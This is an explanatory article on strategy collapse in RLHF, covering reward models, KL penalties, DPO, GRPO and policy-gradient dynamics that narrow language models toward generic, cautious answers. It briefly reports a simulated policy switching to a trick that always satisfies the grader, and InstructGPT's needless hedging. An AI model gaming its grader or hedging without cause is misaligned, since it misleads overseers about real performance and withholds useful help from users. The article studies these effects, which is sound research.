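# Strategy collapse in RLHF: why training on human feedback narrows language models toward generic, cautious answers

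## How RLHF trains a model, and what strategy collapse means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and remains standard in building chat assistants. These assistants often show strategy collapse, meaning that they give fewer kinds of answer than the models they started from. The answers that remain tend to be formulaic and safe. Whether a model's answers narrow, whether they also become more cautious, and whether reinforcement learning is the cause are separate questions, and all of them depend on what each stage of training does.

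### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing tokens one at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues a text and has no particular tendency to answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how a base model and an assistant respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from Llama 3.1, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

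Everything between those two models is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose recipe became the pattern for later assistants. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. SFT already makes a model narrower than its base on purpose, to steer it away from unwanted text like the gambling law.

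The model can be treated as a policy, π(y | x), which gives the probability of response y to prompt x. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job to open a bakery. After SFT, the model gives a balanced list of considerations with probability 0.60, a direct recommendation with probability 0.30, and an unusual reframing, such as asking whether the user wants to run a business or just to bake, with probability 0.10. These numbers are invented, and each kind of response covers an enormous number of wordings. Reinforcement learning starts from this policy, called the reference policy, π_ref, and penalizes the model for moving away from it.

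### Turning comparisons into a score

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A reward model trains on such pairs. It is usually a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

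P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change these probabilities.

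The formula also puts every rater on the same scale, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. Real raters differ; the InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If 73% of raters preferred the balanced list to the reframing in the bakery case, the fitted gap between their scores would be about one point, and the list would outscore the reframing for every user, including those who resemble the other 27%.

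A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of several language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking the latest sources. The rater prefers the second answer, which is correct but also longer and more hedged than the first. The reward model has to learn from other pairs which of those qualities led to the choice.

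### The objective and one update

With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π more often gives responses that π_ref seldom gives. In the bakery case, a policy that always gave the list, in the same wordings as before, would have a divergence of log(1/0.60), about 0.51. A policy that always gave the reframing would have a divergence of log(1/0.10), about 2.30. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

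Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty also helps preserve variety. Maximising expected reward alone gives a policy no incentive to vary its answers, and without the penalty the policy tends towards what they call "distribution collapse".

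No computer can average over all possible responses, so training works from samples. The policy writes a response y and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, typically an estimate of the average score for that prompt, and the remainder is the advantage, A. A policy-gradient update changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log π(y | x)

where α is the step size and ∇θ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Say the sampled bakery answer is a direct recommendation that scores above average. Its probability rises, and since probabilities sum to one, something else has to fall.

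The average effect of such updates has an exact form in a simple case. Let the policy choose among a few options, each with an adjustable number z_j, and let the probability π_j of option j be proportional to e^(z_j). Then, by an identity that *Abstention as an Action* (2026) uses in a proof, the slope of the average reward J with respect to z_j is

∂J/∂z_j = π_j (r_j − J)

The push on an option therefore depends on both how far its reward exceeds the average and how often the policy already chooses it.

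### PPO, GRPO, RLVR and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, is a policy-gradient method that limits its updates. Once an update has moved the probability of a sampled action past a set margin in the desired direction, PPO stops pushing it that way. Its baseline comes from an additional model that learns to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use that model. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

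PPO and GRPO are update rules, and either can work with any reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a choice of reward in which a program checks whether the answer is correct and returns 1 or 0. A single training run can therefore use both GRPO and RLVR. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, likewise say that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and little in the structure of the algorithms. Still, results from one setting may not carry over to the other. Lambert reports that many RLVR runs drop the KL penalty, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when every correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward does not depend on how the model spreads probability among the correct answers.

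Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the difference in reward between two responses to one prompt equals β times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and its reference:

−log σ(β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

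DPO optimizes the same objective from the same kind of data without a policy gradient. If it narrows a model just as much, updates from sampled answers cannot fully explain the narrowing.

Developers usually combine several of these methods to train an assistant. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe runs SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. A difference in variety between a base model and a released assistant could come from any of those stages.

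### What counts as strategy collapse

A response strategy is a recognisable way of answering a prompt, such as the list, the recommendation or the reframing, shared by many differently worded responses. Strategy collapse occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on one or a few strategies although others are also acceptable. In the bakery example, a policy whose probabilities for these three strategies went from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 would have collapsed, although it would still produce the reframing about once in a hundred tries.

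Strategy collapse means losing acceptable strategies, because good training is supposed to remove bad answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning problems. Moving probability from failed solutions to successful ones is learning, and collapse begins only when distinct valid solutions lose probability. The bakery question is harder to judge, since no program can check which answers are acceptable.

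Mode collapse is the older and broader name for a generative model's loss of variety. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it for chatbots that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme and for image generators whose images share a recognisable look. Model collapse is a different problem, in which models gradually lose rare content when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote.

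Huang, Xu and Li (2026) use "strategy collapse" in a narrower technical sense in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of reasoning attempts that training updates reinforce or suppress together, and they identify these groups by comparing gradients, not by what a reader would recognise as a strategy. In a check on mathematics problems, the groups corresponded to different solution methods. They study collapse in RLVR, where it ends in a sudden loss of accuracy, and prove a theorem about it. A model that gives advice can lose its variety without a sudden loss of accuracy.

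Narrowing does not determine whether the remaining answers are generic or cautious. An answer is generic if the model gives it regardless of who asks, as when a would-be baker with two years' savings and one with three children and a loan receive the same list. It is cautious if the model refuses, hedges or picks the safe option. A model that told everyone to resign tomorrow would be generic but reckless, while one that gave twenty different reasons for declining to advise would be cautious but, in a sense, varied. To show that answers are generic, a researcher has to change the asker and see whether the answer changes. To show caution, the researcher has to count refusals and hedges, or measure the risk in the recommended option, and have some idea of how much caution the case deserves. Ouyang and colleagues mention "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's faults, which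 is evidence of caution but does not establish how many strategies the model uses.

### Four measures of variety

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. The bakery policy has an entropy of 0.90. Raising e to that power gives the effective number of strategies, about 2.5 out of 3. After the probabilities shift to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.38 and the effective number is about 1.5. The calculation is simple once the responses are sorted into strategies, but researchers can disagree about how to sort them. Measuring entropy over tokens avoids the sorting but mostly reflects wording, so a model that phrases one list a hundred ways can have high entropy.

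Embedding distance is meant to compare responses by meaning rather than wording. A separate model converts each response into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and the researcher averages the distance over all pairs of samples. If two versions of the balanced list are 0.05 apart and a reframing is 0.50 from both, the average is 0.35. With three versions of the list, it would be 0.05. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared this measure with a count of distinct word sequences in the Olmo 3 family of models. After post-training, the word count held steady or rose while the embedding distance fell, so the responses expressed similar ideas in varied wording. Embedding distance can also miss opposite meanings, since "Open the bakery" and "don't open the bakery" share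 a topic and nearly all their words and may land close together.

The Vendi score turns the similarities among K samples into an effective number of distinct outputs. It equals 1 when all the samples are identical and K when they have nothing in common. The calculation arranges the pairwise similarities in a table, divides by K, finds the table's eigenvalues (numbers that show how many independent directions the samples occupy), and raises e to the power of their entropy. Two unrelated pairs of identical answers score 2, while three identical answers and one unrelated answer score about 1.75. If the similarities come from embeddings, the score misses any differences that the embeddings miss.

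Where a program can check answers, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On a test of two problems, one model might solve each problem on half of its attempts, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model's score rises to almost 100%, while the second's stays at 50%. A high pass@k does not prove variety, because a model that wrote the same correct proof for each problem every time would score 100% at any k.

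## What the RLHF objective asks for in theory

Entropy, embedding distance, the Vendi score and pass@k are all measured on a model after training. But the policy that would do best on the RLHF objective has an exact formula, so its variety can be calculated before any training. Any narrowing in that policy comes from the objective, not the training algorithm.

### The best policy for a given reward

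For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The probabilities π(y) must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the slope with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

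r(y) − β [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must also be the same for every response. The higher a response scores, the further its probability has to rise relative to the reference policy. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so the probabilities add up to one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) restates the classical result that, for any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimum.

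Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the optimum depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β, so β = 0.1 means little without the scale of the scores. DPO has the same optimum as PPO and GRPO, so switching to DPO does not by itself make the training target more varied.

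### With no penalty at all

When β is zero, only the average reward counts. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration would not prevent this, because the result holds even if the algorithm samples uniformly from all possible sequences. A better reward model would not prevent it either, because even a perfect one would give some response the highest score. For the bakery question, the optimum could be a single list in a single wording.

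Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues concede that one might want only the best output in translation or summarisation. But they argue that a full distribution is still useful there, because developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty and to choose better outputs by comparing samples.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when several answers tie for the highest reward, as correct answers usually do in RLVR, infinitely many policies are optimal, including one that always gives the same correct answer.

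### Small score gaps become large odds

With a penalty, the easiest way to see how varied the optimum is is to compare two responses, a and b. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other cancels Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its analysis on this ratio, which depends exponentially on the gap in scores divided by β.

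In the bakery example, the reference policy gives the list a probability of 0.60, the direct recommendation 0.30 and the reframing 0.10. Suppose the list scores 0.1 more than either of the others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the list over either one only 52.5% of the time. The optimum is then as follows.

| Scores and penalty | List | Recommendation | Reframing | Odds of list over recommendation | Effective number of strategies |
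|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores, any β | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 | 2.5 |
| List ahead by 0.1, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.4 |
| List ahead by 0.1, β = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5.4 to 1 | 1.8 |
| List ahead by 0.1, β = 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 44,000 to 1 | 1.0 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used setting. At that setting, if the reference policy finds two responses equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as probable. In their simulation with 100 options, strengthening the penalty by raising β spread probability over more of the high-scoring options but also left more of it on the low-scoring ones.

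The table treats each strategy as one option, which is accurate only if all wordings of a strategy get the same score. If their scores differ, probability also concentrates on the highest-scoring wordings within each strategy when the penalty is weak.

The optimum can favour a response that the reference policy gave less often. Two responses become equally likely when the one with the lower reference probability outscores the other by β times the difference in their log reference probabilities. The list starts six times as likely as the reframing, so the reframing must score β · log 6 higher to become equally likely. That is 0.18 at β = 0.1 and 0.018 at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a simulation with two good regions, a likelier one scoring 0.75 and a less likely one scoring 1.0. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy did change which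 region it favoured between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The mathematics does not favour caution, either. If a reward model scored "resign tomorrow" slightly above every other answer, a weak penalty would produce a policy that nearly always told people to resign. The formula shows how a small preference for cautious answers could become a large one, but that preference has to come from the reward model's scores.

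### Equal scores preserve the starting proportions

If all three bakery strategies earn the same score, the exponential in the odds formula equals one, so the proportions stay at 6:3:1 for every β. Lowering the penalty therefore doesn't make the reframing more likely.

Dymetman illustrates the same point with five possible outputs, three of them correct. The base model gives the correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two wrong ones 0.25 each. As β falls towards zero, the optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct outputs and zero for the wrong ones. The probability of each correct output doubles, so their relative proportions stay the same. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because one could sample from it by sampling from the base model and discarding the errors.

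GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless count equal rewards as a second cause of collapse, alongside weak penalties. They want every high-scoring response to have a high probability, and a target that copies a lopsided reference policy doesn't meet that standard. If SFT has already produced a model that gives the list 97% of the time, the optimum with equal scores also gives it 97% of the time. The RLHF objective then fails to restore variety, but the narrowing itself happened during SFT. They also propose changing the rewards to even out the target.

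### Reversing the penalty

The standard penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's own responses. A natural suggestion is to replace it with the forward KL divergence, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses. The forward KL grows without limit as the trained policy's probability for any of those responses approaches zero, so it has a reputation for keeping a distribution broad.

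GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reputation comes from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. When the forward KL divergence serves as a penalty on reward maximisation, and no response outside the reference policy's range scores higher than those within it, the optimum is

β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest score that makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal scores, this again reproduces the reference proportions. With the list ahead by 0.1 and β = 0.01, it gives the list a probability of 0.96, the recommendation 0.03 and the reframing 0.01. That is much less extreme than the result of the standard penalty, under which the other two strategies shared about 0.00003. Still, the effective number of strategies drops from 2.5 to 1.2, so changing the direction of the penalty softens the concentration without removing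 it.

### Preference collapse

The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with a question on which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other. A reward model that captures this split perfectly gives the first response a slightly higher score. Maximising that score with no penalty then produces a policy that always gives the majority's choice.

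A penalty moderates this by an amount that depends on β. If raters split 60–40 between two responses and the reference policy gives both the same probability, their scores under the Bradley-Terry model differ by log 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimal policy then favors the preferred response by odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1. At β = 0.1, that is about 58 to 1, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the policy. At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes 98–2. The policy reproduces the raters' proportions only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

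Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy virtually disregards a minority's preferences, and they trace it mainly to a lopsided reference policy. The reference policy can even override a majority. If it favours one response by 99 to 1 while 60% of raters prefer the other, the optimal policy at β = 1 still gives the less popular response a probability of 98.5%. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias, so they designed a different regulariser.

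To see how lopsided reference policies are, they drew pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the model gave one response a far higher probability than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may be responsible, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens and tends to shrink with every token added. That explanation weakens the evidence for strategy collapse. A particular 200-token list can be far less likely than a particular 20-token recommendation, even if the model writes lists more often than recommendations. Comparing strategies would require adding up the probabilities of all their wordings.

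Matching the raters' proportions is also not always the right goal. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a model that matches them will give the wrong answer 40% of the time. Proportions do matter in an example from Xiao and colleagues, where a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. The case against amplifying majorities is strongest for questions like the bakery one, where reasonable people want different answers.

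### Non-zero probabilities can still be negligible

If the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because multiplying a positive number by e^(r/β) never produces zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a corollary and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few actions, but that conclusion does not follow.

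The second half follows only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.01, with the list ahead by 0.1, the recommendation and the reframing keep a combined probability of about 1 in 33,000, so a user would need to ask roughly 23,000 times to have an even chance of seeing either. Reference policies also give whole responses very small probabilities to begin with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that language models usually give every token a non-zero probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be "astronomically small".

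A weak penalty does little to prevent collapse. A policy that always gives the list, with the same range of wordings as the reference policy, has a divergence of 0.51 from it, so the penalty is 0.51β. Its average reward is only 0.04 higher, because the reference policy already gives the list 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.051, which is more than the gain, so the reference policy scores higher on the objective than the fully collapsed one. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.005, well below the gain, so the collapsed policy scores higher. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward responses and still have a small KL divergence from the reference policy.

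The role of β also reconciles two descriptions of the same formula that sound opposed. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues describe the penalised objective as designed to collapse. The penalty preserves variety when β is large compared with the gaps between scores, but preserves little when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the reward term and treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully.

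### Where training departs from the optimum

These results all describe a policy that maximises the objective exactly. Real runs do not reach that optimum, because PPO follows noisy gradient estimates and developers often stop a run early. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias they describe, but argue that it cannot eliminate the bias while the target itself remains biased. A policy from a run stopped early may therefore give more varied answers than the optimal policy.

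The trained model may also be less varied than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of ones to twos, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, and it explains the others only if that ratio was already extreme.

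Dymetman identifies two reasons for such departures. The model may be unable to represent the optimum, or training may fail to find an optimum that the model can represent. The first is demonstrated by a toy model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the one before, so it cannot reliably match the last token to the first unless it repeats itself. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that contain two different tokens.

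When Dymetman let the toy model see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, training with exact gradients still collapsed at weak penalties. The toy model has only 27 possible outputs and is far simpler than a chat assistant, but the result shows that training can collapse even when the optimal model would give varied outputs. RLVR runs without a penalty have no single optimum, so the final model depends on the sequence of updates during training.

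## How policy-gradient updates lock in one strategy

In the simplest model of policy-gradient training, with no KL penalty and several strategies tied for the highest reward, the updates favour whichever of those strategies the policy used most at the start. If the policy uses them equally at the start, sampling noise can still lead it to favour one.

### Why the more common strategy pulls ahead

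In the simple policy with an adjustable number z_j, or logit, for each option, raising z_j slightly increases log π_j at a rate of 1 − π_j and lowers the log probability of every other strategy at a rate of π_j. A policy-gradient update multiplies each of these rates by the reward of the sampled strategy, and the policy samples each strategy k with probability π_k. The average change in z_j therefore matches the slope of the average reward J given earlier:

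π_j r_j (1 − π_j) − π_j · Σ π_k r_k (over the other strategies) = π_j (r_j − J)

Suppose the list and the direct recommendation both earn a reward of 1 and the reframing earns 0. With starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the average reward is 0.90. The three logits change by 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09 times the learning rate. The list and the recommendation both beat the average by 0.10, but the list's logit rises twice as much because the policy samples the list twice as often.

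With a learning rate of 1, one such update gives probabilities of about 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088. The recommendation's probability fell even though it earned the maximum reward, because its logit rose by 0.03 while the probability-weighted average logit rose by 0.036.

Following the same rule in very small steps gives these results:

| Reframing | List | Recommendation | Odds of list over recommendation |
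|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 |
| 1% | 79% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% | 30 to 1 |

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that it never reverses in this model. If two actions tie for the highest reward and at least one other action earns less, the ratio of the more common of the two to the less common keeps rising. Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026).

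The drift occurs only because one strategy, the reframing, earns less than the other two. If all three earned 1, none would beat the average, and the exact gradient would not change the policy. The drift also slows as the reframing disappears, because the advantage of the two good strategies equals the reframing's remaining probability. Moving from one row of the table to the next takes roughly nine times as much training as the previous move, so a real run could easily stop at 4 to 1.

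### How sampling breaks a tie

If the model starts out equally likely to give a list or a recommendation, the exact gradient keeps them equally likely, but a sampled update usually does not. If the first batch happens to contain more lists than recommendations, the update makes lists more likely, so the next batch will probably contain more lists too.

Geodesic simulated this using an update closely related to GRPO and three actions, two of which tied for the highest reward and were equally likely at the start. Individual runs ended with very different proportions of the two good actions, though these proportions varied less with bigger batches and a lower learning rate. The exact gradient would explain why most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number the base model favoured, and sampling noise could explain the runs that settled on the other number.

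A strategy can also gain an early advantage by being easy to reach. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu trained a policy to move through a grid with two equally rewarded destinations. There were 35 routes to the first and 7 to the second, so a policy that chose evenly among routes would reach the first five times as often. The policy trained with GRPO reached both destinations early in training but later went to the first on nearly every attempt, even with an entropy bonus. A response strategy with many acceptable wordings might have a similar advantage over one that works only with precise wording.

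### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues go further and argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable. Their theorem gives the speed at which the log odds of outcome i over outcome j change:

π_i (r_i − J) − π_j (r_j − J)

The factor π in each term produces the feedback loop. A proposed fix cancels this factor by dividing each reward by how often the policy produces that outcome.

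The theorem is correct for this model, but the conclusion is too strong. Every mixture of the list and the recommendation has the same expected reward, so the shift toward the list comes from the update rule rather than the objective, and a different rule can remove it. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, while the ordinary gradient uses the change in parameters. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives its exact form for a softmax policy, which adds the learning rate times r_j to each logit. In the bakery example, the logits for the list, the recommendation and the reframing then change by 1, 1 and 0 times the learning rate. The reframing still disappears, but the odds of list over recommendation stay at 2 to 1. Biologists know this as the replicator equation,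 in which a type spreads at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average.

According to the abstract of the paper by Sinha and colleagues, natural-gradient updates change the log odds in proportion to the difference in reward, so the log odds would not change when rewards are equal.

They also state that the theorem holds with a KL penalty, but their proof contains no penalty term. A penalty would lower the reward for a strategy that has grown beyond its reference probability, which counteracts the feedback. In the bakery example with β = 0.01, the penalty is zero at the starting point, so the odds of the list climb at first. They reach about 4 to 1 before the penalty outweighs the feedback, then return towards 2 to 1. Stopping a run partway could therefore leave a policy narrower than either the reference policy or the optimum. In a table in the same paper, they make the more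 defensible claim that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse".

It is unclear whether training a language model works more like the ordinary or the natural gradient. Mei and colleagues note that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient, which would weaken the rich-get-richer effect. But a language model has no separate logit for each strategy. Its answers all come from the same billions of parameters, so an update from one response can change the probability of many others.

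### Plateaus and permanent mistakes

In the softmax model with exact gradients, some small change will improve a collapsed policy as long as it still sometimes chooses the best action. Mei and colleagues restate a result for the case of a single best action, which says that the length of the gradient is at least the probability of that action times the shortfall in average reward. Such a policy is therefore not stuck in a local optimum, where every small change would lower the average reward although a better policy exists further away.

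The slope can be very shallow, however. Suppose the list earns 0.8, the reframing 1 and the recommendation 0, with the usual starting probabilities. The average reward is 0.58, so the logits of the list and the reframing rise by 0.132 and 0.042 times the learning rate. The list pulls ahead despite its lower reward because it is six times as common. Geodesic simulated the same rewards, with 0.8 for honest attempts at a task and 1 for a trick that always satisfies the grader. When the trick started out rare, the policy first learned to make honest attempts and switched to the trick only after much more training. Someone who stopped the run before the switch might well conclude that the policy had converged.

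Depending on the algorithm, sampling can turn a delay in finding the best action into a permanent failure to find it. In the sampled natural gradient that Mei and colleagues analyse, each update samples one action, divides its reward by its probability, and adds the result to that action's logit. Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average, but it also gives a rare action a very large boost when it is sampled. Because all rewards are positive, even a bad action becomes more likely each time it is sampled, and so more likely to be sampled again. Mei and colleagues prove that every action, including the worst, has some chance of ending up with all the probability. With the same sampling, the ordinary softmax gradient reaches the best action with a probability that approaches one. They also prove that an algorithm that learns only from its own samples can be guaranteed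 to find the best action or can converge faster than a rate of 1/t, but not both.

The baseline also affects whether a policy locks in one strategy. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using the natural gradient and a fixed baseline of −1. Even a reward of 0 is above that baseline, so choosing the worse action makes the policy more likely to choose it again. The paper calls such updates committal. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the policy settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the lowest rate to the highest.

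Chung and colleagues tested a lower and a higher baseline that gave equally noisy gradients, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, the policy committed quickly to one action, sometimes the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best action. The runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline also all found it, although some were slow. PPO and GRPO both subtract an estimate of that average, so failures with a baseline of −1 are weak evidence about RLHF.

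The guarantee for the ordinary gradient is also limited, since it covers one choice from a short list of options, with rewards free of noise. When a task involves many successive decisions, Mei and colleagues note, the constant that governs the speed of convergence can be exponentially small in the number of situations the policy can face. A chat answer takes hundreds of token choices, so convergence could take much longer than any training run. The proofs also assume a single best action, so they don't show which of several equally good strategies survives.

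### When sampled rewards barely vary

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin et al., 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt becomes very small when the rewards of the model's responses have a small standard deviation, even if the average reward is far below what the model could achieve.

A collapsed policy easily ends up in this position. Suppose it gives the list with probability 0.999, for a reward of 0.7, and the reframing with probability 0.001, for a reward of 1. The average update raises the reframing's logit by only 0.0003 times the learning rate. With groups of 16 responses, about 98% of groups contain only lists. If every list scores exactly 0.7, those groups provide no signal.

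A reward model rarely gives two wordings the same score, though, and GRPO commonly divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, so small differences between wordings can produce normal-sized updates. The policy could keep learning how to phrase the list while learning almost nothing about alternatives to it.

### Reinforcement without a limit

Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, blame the collapse on how the advantage is calculated. Their example is a model that completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The baseline starts at 0 and then always equals the most recent reward. The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1. A "party" after it has an advantage of −0.5, and the baseline drops to 0.5. The next "wedding" then has an advantage of 0.5, so it becomes more likely again. The same reward for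 the same word can reinforce it any number of times, until the model almost never writes "party".

They suggest comparing each reward with the value already estimated for that action, so reinforcement stops once the estimate is accurate. In their example, the odds of "wedding" over "party" then settle at e^0.5, about 1.6 to 1. These are also the optimal odds under the KL-penalised objective at β = 1 when the reference policy gives both words the same probability.

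Commenters objected that the oscillating baseline comes from a crude running estimate, and that the advantage itself is sound. They are right about the baseline, but fixing it would not limit the reinforcement. With an exact average as the baseline, the reward for "wedding" exceeds it as long as "party" has any probability, so the log odds still grow without bound. A KL penalty stops this growth. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the log odds level off at 5, or odds of about 148 to 1. Another objection was that a policy should sometimes collapse, such as when one action saves a life and the other is murder.

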